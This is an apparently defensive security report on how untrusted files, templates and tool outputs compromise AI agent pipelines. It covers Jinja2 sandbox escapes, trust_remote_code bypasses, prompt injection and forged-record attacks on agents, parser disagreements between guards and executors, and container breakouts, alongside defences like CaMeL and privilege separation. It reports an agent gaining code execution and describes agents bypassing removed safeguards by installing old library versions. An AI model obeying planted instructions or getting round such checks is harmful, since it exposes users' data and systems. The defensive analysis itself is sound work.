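Agent frameworks also use templates to build the prompts they send to a model. CVE-2025-65106 affected LangChain's prompt templates in applications where attackers could control "template strings (not just template variables)", according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025). Corgea's *LangChain Vulnerable to Template Injection via Attribute Access in Prompt Templates* notes that such a template could read attributes and look up items in the Python objects the application passed to it, but could not call methods. The main danger is therefore disclosure, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-65106* mentions environment variables and configuration data as possible targets. The flaw has a severity score of 8.3, and LangChain fixed it in versions 0.3.80 and 1.0.7, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025).

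Most LangChain applications use templates that their own programmers wrote, so an outsider cannot reach the flaw. Applications are exposed if they let customers write their own prompts or load prompts from a shared collection. An agent can also create the problem if a user asks it to turn instructions on a web page into a reusable prompt, because the page's text becomes part of a template.

Dataset repositories usually contain a settings file that tells the loader which data files belong together. If a developer lets those settings contain expressions, anyone who can publish a dataset can supply a template for the loader to evaluate. An AI agent got code execution on a Hugging Face worker this way in July 2026. According to the security company Elastic, the template engine was Jinja2.

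### Jinja2's sandbox and its four repairs

Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode for templates from untrusted authors. It checks each attribute a template reads and each function it calls, and blocks those that give access to Python's internals. A stricter version also prevents templates from changing lists and dictionaries. CERT/CC recommends the stricter version for chat templates and says, in a statement quoted by The Hacker News, that it "will prevent the execution of arbitrary Python code".

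Every value in Python is linked to its class, and through it to much of the rest of the program. A template can start from an ordinary string and follow these links to functions that open files or start other programs, unless the sandbox blocks every route.

One route, Python's `format` method for strings, has been especially hard to block. The method fills gaps in a text and is in effect a second, smaller template engine. It can also follow links between objects without going through Jinja2's checks. Jinja2's developers released a fix in 2016 that intercepted calls to `format`, and extended it in 2019 to cover a closely related method they had missed. CVE-2024-56326, fixed in version 3.1.5 in December 2024, let a template reach `format` indirectly if the application had added certain functions of its own. Less than three months later, version 3.1.6 fixed CVE-2025-27516. According to NVD's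 *CVE-2025-27516*, one of Jinja2's built-in functions could give a template an unprotected copy of `format`.

The developers had known since 2016 that this method was dangerous, but attackers could still reach it through new combinations of features. A sandbox built inside a language has to block every such combination, and each new feature adds more. The lists of forbidden functions in pickle scanners have the same weakness.

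The sandbox is still worth using, because a malicious template needs an outdated copy of Jinja2 or an unreported flaw to get around it, whereas in the ordinary mode it needs no flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-27516* (2025) notes that attackers can exploit the flaw only if they control the content of a template. Few websites allow this, but programs that use the chat templates in downloaded models always do, so updates matter more than usual for AI pipelines.

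Even a perfect sandbox would leave two problems. A short template can produce enough output to exhaust the worker's memory, so the worker also needs limits on memory and processor time. A chat template determines what text the model receives, so a malicious one can add instructions to every conversation without breaking the sandbox's rules.

### What users accept with `trust_remote_code`

Some repositories contain ordinary Python programs that run on the user's machine. A model with a new design may need code that the standard libraries do not have yet, so its author includes it with the weights. Datasets used to come with loader scripts for a similar reason. Hugging Face's *Create a dataset loading script* describes these as Python files that define how to download and process the data, intended for unsupported formats and complicated preparation. A script could download files from any website.

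Hugging Face's libraries control this code with the `trust_remote_code` option, which is off by default. According to the *Transformers documentation*, users should turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. If a repository needs custom code and the option is off, the library stops with an error. In *FaceHugger*, a report for the security company Zafran, Zaban and Shani (2026) reproduce the error message from diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio. The message includes the file's name, a link to it and the argument that allows it to run.

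Passing the argument lets a stranger's program run with all of the user's permissions. Reading the code first helps only if the user also pins the download to the revision they read, because the repository's owner can change the files at any time.

The error message offers an agent the same shortcut as PyTorch's message about `weights_only`. An agent may be more willing than a busy person to read the code first. But whoever wrote the code can include comments addressed to the agent, so the agent's opinion is not independent evidence that the code is safe.

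### Why the datasets library dropped scripts

Hugging Face's datasets library originally ran loader scripts by default. Since version 2.20.0, users have had to opt in, a change the documentation attributes to "security reasons". Hugging Face also had to protect its own machines, because the dataset viewer on its website must load a dataset to preview it. The company disabled the viewer for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it", according to a post in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*.

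Version 4.0.0 removed support for scripts, along with the `trust_remote_code` option. This was practical because most datasets do not need a script. The library can load CSV, JSON, Parquet, text, images and audio without one, and the owner of a script-based dataset can convert it to one of these formats.

Some older datasets stopped working. In the thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user could not load a standard collection for training models to recognize names in text, and a reply suggested a converted copy. An agent with a shell might instead install version 3.6.0 of the library and turn on the option that allows loader scripts. Older versions with this dangerous feature remain in the package index after new versions drop it, so a worker that should never run loader scripts also needs a restriction on which versions the agent can install.

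A standard format can usually hold a dataset, but a new model design consists partly of new code. The Transformers library, which people use to load and run most language models on the hub, has therefore kept the option to run code supplied with a model.

### Repository code that ran without permission

In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws that let repository code run even when the user had left `trust_remote_code` off. The flaws exposed anyone who relied on the setting to inspect untrusted models safely.

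The most widely reported flaw was CVE-2026-4372 in Transformers. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) explains that one field in a model's configuration file could make the library run an attacker's code during a routine load, with no warning. The attack worked only if the machine also had the kernels package, an add-on that fetches optimized code for graphics processors. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 on 4 March, and Pluto Security, which found it, published the details in June.

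SiliconANGLE reports that the flaw first appeared in version 4.56.0, whereas NVD's *CVE-2026-4372* lists every version before 5.3.0. Upgrading to 5.3.0 or later removes the flaw in either case. Pluto estimates that users downloaded vulnerable versions 232 million times. This is an upper limit on exposure, since many downloads were repeat installations and an unknown share went to machines without the kernels package.

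A second Transformers flaw affected LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) reports that version 5.2.0 of the library read the value of `trust_remote_code` from the model's own configuration file and used it for part of the loading process. The author of an untrusted model could therefore give the consent that this setting is meant to get from the user.

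Zaban and Shani trace the diffusers flaws to how the library checked for custom code while it downloaded a repository, then loaded the files in a separate step without repeating the check. In CVE-2026-44827, the two steps used different rules to recognize custom code, so the second could run a file that the first had missed. CVE-2026-45804 let a repository's owner add code after the check but before the rest of the download. This interval lasted about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests, which makes an attack on one chosen victim impractical. But the owner of a popular repository could make brief changes repeatedly, and eventually some would fall between the check and the rest of someone's download.

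The third record, OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, covers three more ways around the check. According to the record, the check was inside the download function, so any route that avoided this function, such as loading a copy already on disk, also avoided the check.

Agents' workers are unusually likely to meet these conditions. The 0.3-second attack works only on a first download, because files saved from an earlier download remove the gap it relies on. A disposable container starts with no saved files, so every job involves a first download. A cautious agent that downloaded a repository, inspected it and then loaded it from the disk would have used a route with no check.

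Hugging Face fixed all of these bugs in diffusers 0.38.0 by moving the check to the step that loads the code (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*). Pinning a revision also helps, because both steps then refer to the same version of the repository.

Zaban and Shani also found a related problem in Transformers that affects users who have given permission. Some loading routes can fetch a newer version of the code than the one the library started with. The library prints a warning and runs the new code anyway, and on an unattended worker nobody reads the warning.

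CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (September 2026) described a milder flaw, CVE-2026-80047. For one kind of custom code, Transformers saves the repository's file to disk before it checks for permission. If the user refuses, the file doesn't run, but it stays on disk, and a later load that the user trusts might use it.

No patch existed when CERT/CC published the note. The affected versions are uncertain, because the note lists 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 while a machine-readable copy from CERT/CC lists 4.57.0 to 5.16.1. An operator can avoid relying on either list by giving each job its own cache and deleting that cache afterwards.

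### Log4Shell: running code by writing a log entry

Programs record events in logs, and the entries often include text from outside, such as an email's subject, a file name or the name of a visitor's browser. Most programmers consider logging harmless because the program only stores the text.

Log4j 2, a logging library used in a great many Java programs, could replace special expressions with values such as the date or a setting. This was useful in its configuration files, but the library also did it in log messages, including any text that came from outsiders. One kind of expression made the library contact a server at an address given in the text, and the reply could make the Java program load and run code from that server. This flaw, CVE-2021-44228, became known as Log4Shell in December 2021 and received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

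Log4Shell is template injection in Log4j, a logging library that few people thought of as a template engine. Version 2.15.0 turned off the evaluation of log messages by default, but the fix was incomplete in some configurations, and version 2.16.0 removed the feature.

The flaw made it much harder to judge whether an attacker could reach vulnerable code. A pipeline may reject a malformed invoice at the first check and then log the reason along with the offending text, so the rejection itself passes the text to the logging library. The log may then go to a central system that no outsider can contact, where any vulnerable Java program that logs the text again will evaluate it. Operators therefore have to treat a log entry as untrusted input wherever it goes. This matters more for agents because they log a lot of outside text, including tool output, web pages and error messages.

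### ExifTool: the program that was cleaning the pictures

ExifTool reads and edits metadata stored in pictures and documents, such as the date and place of a photo. It is written in Perl, which can evaluate text as code while a program is running. ExifTool used this to decode special characters in the metadata of DjVu files, a format for scanned documents, but did not filter the text well enough first. A malicious file could therefore run code when ExifTool read it. The flaw, CVE-2021-22204, affected versions from 7.44 until the fix in 12.24.

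GitLab, a platform for hosting software projects, ran ExifTool on uploaded pictures to remove private metadata. It meant to accept only ordinary photo formats. But ExifTool, like ImageMagick, identifies a file by its contents, so a DjVu file with a photo's extension could reach the vulnerable code. GitLab released a fix in April 2021. Attackers later exploited unpatched servers without needing an account.

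ExifTool's flaw is rated 7.8, on the assumption that a person must open the malicious file. The GitLab flaw it caused, CVE-2021-22205, is rated 10.0 because the server opened every upload automatically. An agent's worker also opens files without waiting for a person.

GitLab ran the tool to protect its users' privacy, and nobody needed the DjVu feature. A step that cleans or inspects files also parses them, and it runs on every file, including those later steps would have rejected.

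### Comparing the remedies

Removing the evaluation is the most reliable remedy. ExifTool's developer replaced the evaluated text with ordinary decoding, and Log4j's developers stopped looking for expressions in messages. Users lost little from either change, because almost nobody had wanted an outsider's text to run. Removing dataset scripts was more disruptive, but the data could move to other formats. Operators can also remove part of the risk from chat templates, because many programs that serve models accept a template from the operator in place of the one in the model file. A reviewed copy prevents both code execution and hidden instructions, but the operator must then maintain a template for each model.

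Template engines without logic, such as Mustache, offer less protection than their description suggests. They limit what a template can do because they only insert values and have no loops or calculations in the usual sense. Safety's *CVE-2025-65106* (2025) reports that the LangChain flaw affected Mustache templates as well as Jinja2 templates and Python's simple built-in format. Templates in all three could look inside the objects they received. An engine without logic is therefore safe only if the application passes it nothing but plain text and numbers. Chat templates are also too complicated for such an engine.

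Sandboxed evaluation suits cases where outsiders need to supply logic. It is stronger when the template language is more separate from the program running it. Jinja2's sandbox has to stop templates from reaching the rest of a Python program that is only a few attribute lookups away. Some developers have instead rewritten the parts of Jinja2 that chat templates need as small, separate engines, including in C++. Templates in these engines have no Python objects to reach, although the C++ versions can have memory errors.

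Rendering templates in a separate process limits the harm from a sandbox escape, even one that nobody anticipated. Rendering a chat template needs only a list of messages and produces only text, so a small process can do it without keys, files or a network connection. A template that escapes Jinja2's sandbox would then have access to one conversation and little else. The process must start with an empty environment so that it doesn't inherit its parent's keys. The operator must also trust the output no more than they trust the template's author, because a template can still add instructions to it.

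When a task needs code from a repository, isolation is the only one of these remedies that works. The task depends on running the code, so the operator cannot remove the evaluation, and a template sandbox has no effect on a full Python program. An operator who allows `trust_remote_code` should therefore assume that the repository's author controls the worker while the job runs, and choose what to put on that worker accordingly.

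## When parsed text steers the agent's tools

Even when a pipeline extracts a file's text correctly, whoever wrote the file can influence what the agent does next. The extracted text enters the model's context, the model writes a tool call, and another program carries it out.

### From a sentence to a command

A tool call is a short piece of structured text, usually JSON, that names a tool and gives its arguments. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, trace what happens to the call after the model writes it. Several programs may parse and repackage the arguments, and a guard may approve or refuse the call. An executor then runs it, often by inserting the arguments into a command, a file path or a database query.

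Suppose the accounts software has an old function that looks up a vendor's past invoices. It builds a database query by pasting in the vendor's name, which is careless, but nothing went wrong because employees always picked the name from a list. A supplier's PDF could reach the PDF library and the OCR engine, but not this function. Then the company turns the function into a tool for its agent, and the model fills in names that it reads on invoices. The supplier can now influence the function's input, so an outsider can reach the flaw even though the function's code hasn't changed.

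The exposed code therefore includes every function behind the agent's tools, as well as the parsers. A "not affected" statement made because no adversary controls the input may become false once someone registers the function as a tool. The langchain-core flaw was similar, since text could pass through a model into a saved field that a loader later trusted.

The model may ignore the supplier's text, shorten it or reword it, so any single attempt may fail. Administrators can't count on this as a check, because a model may refuse to act on a piece of text on one run and act on it on the next.

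The potential harm depends on what the tool's argument can express. An outsider can do little through a tool that accepts only an invoice number, but a tool that accepts a whole query exposes everything the database account is allowed to do, and a shell or code interpreter accepts entire programs.

### Flowise's CSV agent

Flowise is a drag-and-drop tool for building applications on language models. Its CSV Agent component has a model write a Python program to analyse a table, and then runs the program. In versions before 3.1.3, an attacker could send a prompt that led the model to write a malicious program, which Flowise ran on its server. The attacker needed no account, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.5.

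Flowise checked each program before running it, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-70477* explains that the check relied on a blocklist that a malicious program could get around, and that the program then ran without a sandbox. An earlier flaw in the same part of Flowise also let attackers run code until version 3.1.0, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-41264* attributes it to the lack of proper sandboxing. *CVE-2026-70477* suggests that this problem remained.

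Both records describe an attacker who sends a prompt to the application, so they don't show that a malicious CSV file would be enough. But if an application copies column headings or cells into the prompt, the file's author has a similar way to attack it.

Filters on shell commands are no more dependable. According to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), the security company Adversa AI bypassed them in 10 of 11 open-source agents, because matching strings in a command does not show how the Bash shell will interpret it.

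### Planted text in company databases

Data agents answer questions about a company's data by writing database queries and Python programs. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four open-source agents (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial ones, from Databricks and Google's BigQuery. They defined 14 attack techniques and had a language model write 25 test inputs for each, tailored to the tables in real test databases. They finalized all 350 inputs before running any. Repeating the tests on DB-GPT with three other models brought the total number of tests to 3,075.

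In two of the techniques, the attacker plants query text or program code in an ordinary field, such as a note or a column description, and the agent includes it in the next query or program it writes. Query injection succeeded in 0% to 48% of tests on the open-source agents, and code injection in 16% to 68%. Databricks blocked both completely. BigQuery's agent, which runs only database queries, let through 24% of the query injections. These rates count any unauthorized effect as a success, even one confined to a single answer. Each rate is based on 25 tests, so one test changes it by four percentage points.

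Switching DB-GPT's model from DeepSeek-V3.2 to GPT-5.2 reduced code injection from 68% to 16% but raised query injection from 24% to 48%.

Isolation had a clearer effect. DB-GPT runs generated code in a Docker container. Of the 150 attempts to hijack it, 11.3% affected the container and none reached beyond it. On each of the other three open-source agents, between 2.7% and 9.3% of attempts reached the host machine, the network or files outside the workspace. Some of these attempts could set up scheduled tasks that kept triggering the attacker's actions.

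Databricks was far better at resisting code than false information. When an attacker's document contradicted the database, for example by giving a wrong calculation rule, Databricks produced a figure close to the attacker's in 80% of tests, and BigQuery's agent in 84%. An attacker can add such a document as an ordinary upload, and misleading text can also survive conversion into another format.

A valid query can also do damage. One request led LAMBDA to combine every row of one 13.8-million-row table with every row of another the same size, and the agent stopped responding for 30 minutes. A filter for malicious commands would not flag this query, so the database needs its own limits on time and memory.

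### Forged records

Developers have trained recent models to ignore instructions that arrive in data, which helps. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried 935 conventional prompt injections on an agent running GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates work with email, bank accounts and similar services. Only 0.2% succeeded. Their own attack, agent data injection, succeeded in 49.1% of 108 cases on the same agent.

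An attacker can mislead the model with false facts alone, so there is no instruction for it to ignore. When a tool returns an email, the mail system supplies the sender's address and the sender writes the body. The model receives both as one block of text, with punctuation marking where each field begins and ends. If the body imitates this layout, the model may read part of it as a second email, apparently from a colleague. It then carries out the user's real request using the forged email.

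An ordinary parser would not make this mistake, because it accepts only exact punctuation, and tools routinely neutralize any punctuation inside a field. A model relies on resemblance, so imitations that a parser would have treated as plain text often misled the models.

Choi and colleagues measured this in models without the rest of an agent. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 157 test cases drawn from emails, calendars, GitHub comments, web pages and other sources. With no added defence, the attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases on JSON records and in 33.3% to 100% on web pages.

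The commercial products Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI could also run a stranger's command because a comment on a software project seemed to come from the project's maintainer. All three asked the user for approval first, but the explanation they displayed was based on the same forged record, so even a careful user could easily have approved the command.

ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, resisted the version of the attack aimed at web pages. It labels page elements with random codes that an attacker cannot predict. When Choi and colleagues added random codes to field names in the AgentDojo test, the attack's success rate fell from 49.1% to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%. The attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an invented transaction in an account total.

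### One call, two readings

A guard, whether a program or a person, protects the worker only if the call it approves is the call that runs. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that it often is not. For example, JSON's rules do not specify which value counts when the same name appears twice. If the guard uses the first value and the executor uses the last, the action that runs is not the one the guard approved, and the audit log does not show the difference. Pickle scanners fail in much the same way when they interpret a file differently from the loader.

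The researchers gave identical inputs to 12 parsers and to five validators, which check a call against its declared format. Of 55 pairs of parsers in real use, 43 disagreed about the value of at least one name that was repeated or disguised, for example by changing its capitalization. In a simulated airline task, the guard approved cancelling the user's own reservation, but the executor cancelled another customer's.

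The airline attack requires control of a component that relays the call, such as a gateway between the model's provider and the agent. An attacker who can only write a document can do less, because none of the ten models tested put a repeated or disguised name into the call itself. But some tools accept JSON text inside an argument, and the models copied such text faithfully. The researchers replayed 84 of these calls, and in 82 of them a guard written in Python approved a harmless value while an executor written in Go used the attacker's value.

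A malicious tool provider can also get an agent to leak user data. In one test, the attacker copied a familiar file-reading tool, added a field and planted a note explaining what to put in it. The models sent the user's workstation name through this field in 29 of 30 trials. The guard approved every call, and the field never appeared in its log.

### Typed and parameterized arguments

The easiest defence is to restrict the values a tool argument can take. A typed argument must be a number, a date or one of a fixed set of choices, so a sentence from an invoice is not a valid value.

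Some arguments, such as a vendor's name, have to be free text. Parameterization keeps this text separate from the command. The programmer writes the query in advance with a placeholder for the name, and the database receives the query and the name separately, so it never interprets part of the name as a query. This would fix the old vendor lookup. A tool can similarly start another program with a list of arguments instead of a line for a shell to interpret, although the program may still treat a value as one of its options.

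Neither technique helps when the argument is itself a program, as with a shell, Flowise's CSV agent or a data agent that writes its own queries. If a few fixed queries are enough, the company can replace the general tool with those. Harmful values can also have the correct type, such as a valid bank account number that belongs to an attacker.

Checking types does little when programs read the same call differently. Of 7,412 inputs that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz created, 361 triggered the attacker's action without a defence, and 352 still did after strict validation. The researchers recommend parsing each call once, discarding any field not in the approved format, and giving the result to both the guard and the executor, with a cryptographic seal if it crosses a network. This stopped every input. It ensures that the approved call is the one that runs, but the guard still has to recognize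 a bad call.

### Tracking where each value came from

To block a payment to the attacker's account, the system needs a record that the account number came from an invoice. Provenance tracking attaches a label to each value and passes the label on to anything the program derives from it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, CaMeL checks these labels against policies written for that tool. The company could require the account number in any payment to come from its own vendor records, so that a number printed on an invoice couldn't redirect the money.

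Writing such policies for every tool takes a lot of work, and the tracking can fail. In Choi and colleagues' tests, 23.1% of the forged-record attacks succeeded against CaMeL's normal mode. The researchers traced this to a bug that dropped the labels when a model extracted values from a tool's output, and reported it to the developers. No attack succeeded in the strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence.

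Indirect influence is hard to track completely. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that changes a variable only if a customer's balance is below some amount. An unchanged variable reveals that the balance is not below that amount, but CaMeL updates the variable's label only when the change happens. Garby and colleagues built an alternative system and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its labels track every such flow.

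Only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded against their system. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent this kind of attack because the user told the agent to trust the file. The system could block it only by refusing the legitimate task as well.

### Separating the planner from the reader

CaMeL combines labels with an idea from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). One model, the planner, receives the user's request and chooses the tools. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text.

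CaMeL's planner writes a short Python program before the agent has read any outside data. For an invoice, the program might use the second model to extract the vendor, the amount and the due date, then look up the vendor and draft a purchase document. The program stores the second model's output in variables that the planner never reads. An instruction in the invoice's small print to change the bank details therefore cannot add a step to the program.

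Parsed text can still affect the answers. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating the planner from this text protects the sequence of actions but not necessarily the data. With CaMeL's policies turned off, 25.0% of Choi and colleagues' attacks succeeded because forged records misled the model that read them. The planner can also undo the separation by accident. In Garby and colleagues' tests, the user asked an agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a program that turned each instruction into a tool call.

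CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL separately on three cooperating agents. The first read job applications from a database, a coordinator summarized them, and the third was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. The third agent treated everything it received as its user's request, so it followed an instruction planted in the database and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers propose passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels.

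Qu and colleagues identify two further gaps. Outside text can distort a model's judgement without giving it an instruction, as when a research paper that praises itself sways an agent reviewing it. CaMeL also assumes that every tool does only what its description says, so it does not protect against malicious tools.

### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in task completion in CaMeL's earlier evaluations as comparatively modest. Later tests on AgentDojo, including those in *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, found a much larger drop. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a November study of prompt injection, also found that CaMeL completed few tasks.

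| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, strict mode | 0% | 36.5% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, policies on | 0% | 37.5% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0% | 29.9% |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | 2.5% | 27.5% |

The tests used different models, attacks and settings, so small differences between the rows mean little. But Choi and colleagues' undefended agent completed 86.5% of its tasks, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed half as many tasks with the policies on.

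*The Devil is in the Context* also tested PromptArmor, which asks a model to find and remove injected instructions. The agent using it completed 90% of tasks and let through 7.5% of attacks, compared with 17.5% for the undefended agent. That looks like a better trade-off for many companies, but a tool that searches for instructions may miss forged records, which contain none. Llama Prompt Guard 2, another detector that Choi and colleagues tested, caught about a third of the conventional injections and none of the 108 forged records.

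Some of CaMeL's drawbacks come from planning in advance. The planner has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing any of it, so developers must document the exact layout of that output. Better models cope with this more easily. With policies off, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested on industrial tasks, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Even a better planner can't complete tasks that the policies forbid, such as paying a bill according to instructions in a file.

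CaMeL suits routine invoice processing because the steps hardly vary and a person can handle the exceptions. It works poorly for an agent that explores unfamiliar files with a shell, since each step depends on the result of the last one. In both cases, the PDF library processes the supplier's file before any model receives the text, so CaMeL does not prevent a malicious file from triggering a memory error in that library.

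## Confining the process that parses

An operator who can't rule out flaws in a PDF library can still limit what an attacker gains by exploiting them. The library only has to read one file and return text and page images, so the operating system can stop its process from doing anything else. Server programmers developed this approach more than twenty years ago.

### How OpenSSH split itself in two

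OpenSSH is the usual program for logging in to remote servers. Its server accepts data from anyone on the internet before verifying who they are. It also needs superuser rights, for example to use the machine's private key and to open terminals. When the same process handled network data and held these rights, a single memory error in the code for network packets could give a stranger full control of the machine.

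In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) divide the program using a technique called privilege separation. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts a child process that handles all the network traffic. The child runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty directory, where it can't create files. For any operation that requires privilege, it sends the monitor a short request.

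The monitor accepts only the few requests that make sense at that point in the login, and shuts down if it receives any other. The requests also reveal as little as possible. For instance, the child can request a signature but can't get the private key. After a successful login, the child has only the logged-in user's permissions.

The researchers examined five known flaws that could give an attacker superuser rights, three of which could be exploited without logging in. Privilege separation would have contained all five, including some that were unknown when it was designed. One was in zlib, a compression library by other developers, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found it. Most ingestion pipelines also depend on other people's parsers.

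Adding privilege separation to OpenSSH meant changing about 950 of its 44,000 lines and writing roughly 3,000 new ones. Afterwards, two-thirds of the code, counting libraries, ran without special privileges. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, a difference smaller than the normal variation between logins. Privilege separation is now mandatory, according to OpenSSH's documentation.

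A compromised child process could still connect to other machines on the local network or use up memory and processor time. Provos and colleagues also assumed that the kernel, the core of the operating system, had no flaws the child could exploit, an assumption that has held up less well than the rest of the design.

### Chromium's Rule of 2

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, turned this experience into a guideline for programmers. *The Rule Of 2*, in *Chromium Docs*, allows a piece of code to have at most two of three properties: untrustworthy input, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. Chromium's security team generally refuses new code with all three. Willison (2025) dates the guideline to 2019.

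Unsafe languages include C and C++. Privilege is relative, but any process running under a person's account counts as highly privileged because it can use all of that person's data. Input from the internet is untrustworthy unless the program can verify cryptographically that the input came from a trusted company.

The rule mainly targets memory errors, which seemed to cause all but about 5 of Chromium's 130 public critical flaws as of March 2019. The rule would permit a Python program with full privileges to load a stranger's pickle file, since Python is memory-safe. An ingestion pipeline should therefore treat it as a minimum. Some older Chromium code breaks the rule, such as the Windows version's networking process, which is written in C++ and does not run in a sandbox by default.

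### Splitting the PDF stage

The one-container invoice worker has all three properties, because a C or C++ library parses a stranger's PDF in a process that holds the mailbox token and the database password. Calling the library from Python doesn't help, because the parsing still happens in C or C++. Chromium treats a Java interface to a C++ image library as unsafe for the same reason.

The company has to remove one property. It needs suppliers' files, and a supplier's digital signature would not show that the supplier's computer was free of malware. A parser in a memory-safe language is a good choice where one exists, but Apache Tika's PDF flaws show that such a parser can still read local files. The company has the most control over the parser's privileges.

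In a design modeled on OpenSSH, a small coordinator would keep the mailbox token and the accounting role but never parse a PDF. For each invoice, it would start a parser process with an empty environment and pass it the file already open. Unix systems let one process pass an open file to another, and Provos and colleagues used this to give OpenSSH's child process terminals that it could not open itself. The parser can load its fonts and settings before the restrictions begin. After that, it doesn't need permission to open files and can run without it, so if the document refers to another path, the parser can't open it.

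The coordinator also has to treat the parser's reply as untrusted, because a compromised parser can send anything. Python's standard `multiprocessing` module uses pickle to pass objects between processes, so a compromised parser could send a pickle that runs code in the coordinator. Using plain text or JSON with a size limit avoids this.

When an agent has a shell, the whole shell belongs in the unprivileged sandbox, because the agent may run any parser from it. The program that calls the model and holds the credentials can stay outside the sandbox and pass commands in.

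Privilege separation does not address prompt injection, because the parser still passes the supplier's text to the model. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a variant of Chromium's rule to that problem. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these: untrustworthy input, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The invoice agent has all three, which is a good reason for a person to check its drafts.

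### System-call filters

A program must make a system call to the kernel to reach anything outside its own memory, such as a file or a network connection. On Linux, a process can use seccomp to install a filter on its own system calls. The process can't remove the filter afterwards, so it also limits an attacker who later takes over the PDF library.

A parser behind a system-call filter still shares the kernel with every other program on the machine and can reach flaws in the code behind the permitted calls. The filter can check only a call's number and its simple arguments, not a file name, so a parser allowed to open files can open any file its account can read. This is another reason to pass the parser an open file and forbid it to open more.

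A system-call filter adds almost nothing to start-up time. gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023) describes the overhead at run time as "not insubstantial", because the kernel has to check every system call. A decoder spends most of its time on arithmetic and makes few system calls, so the filter should slow it only slightly. It also needs so few kinds of system call that its filter can be very strict, whereas a filter for an agent's shell has to permit almost everything that ordinary programs do.

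### Containers and the shared kernel

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the machine, with separate files, process lists and network settings. Because these are ordinary processes with extra restrictions, a container starts quickly and runs at close to normal speed. All containers on a machine use the same kernel, and the software that sets them up runs with high privileges on the host.

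Docker, Podman and Kubernetes (a system that runs containers across many machines) all create containers with a program called runc by default. Versions 1.1.11 and earlier of runc accidentally left one of its own file handles open to processes in new containers, which could use it to access the host's files. OSV's *CVE-2024-21626* (2024) scores the flaw's severity at 8.6, and Launchpad's *CVE 2024-21626* lists the fix in version 1.1.12. An attacker could exploit the flaw with a malicious container image, or wait for someone to start an extra process in a container the attacker already controlled. Sarai (2024), in *runc*, warned that the flaw allowed full container breakouts.

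Three more runc flaws followed in November 2025: CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. Each could let a container write to special files that control the host's kernel and so take over the host. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, scores each at 7.3 but expects a much higher rating for systems such as Docker and Kubernetes. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 contain the fixes. The developers had already discussed the attack behind CVE-2025-52881 at conferences and were working on a fuller defence when researchers reported it.

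Attackers can exploit the 2025 flaws only if they influence how a container starts, usually through an untrusted image. A supplier's PDF can't do that, because the company builds the worker's image itself. An agent might give attackers that influence, though, if it downloads a software project and builds the project's container to try it out, because the build instructions can include the settings the attack requires.

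Sarai recommends running the container's programs without superuser rights, or mapping the container's superuser to an ordinary account on the host. The Linux security modules AppArmor and SELinux are less dependable because attackers can use CVE-2025-52881 to bypass them. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) adds that in Kubernetes, an attacker who escapes a container could gain control of every other container on the machine and possibly the whole cluster.

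Updating runc does not fix flaws in the kernel itself. On 29 April 2026, researchers disclosed CVE-2026-31431, known as Copy Fail, which affects Linux kernels going back to 2017. Docker (2026) explains that an attacker running code in an ordinary container, without special permissions, could alter the kernel's in-memory copies of files. The kernel shares those copies across the machine, so the changes also reach the host and other containers.

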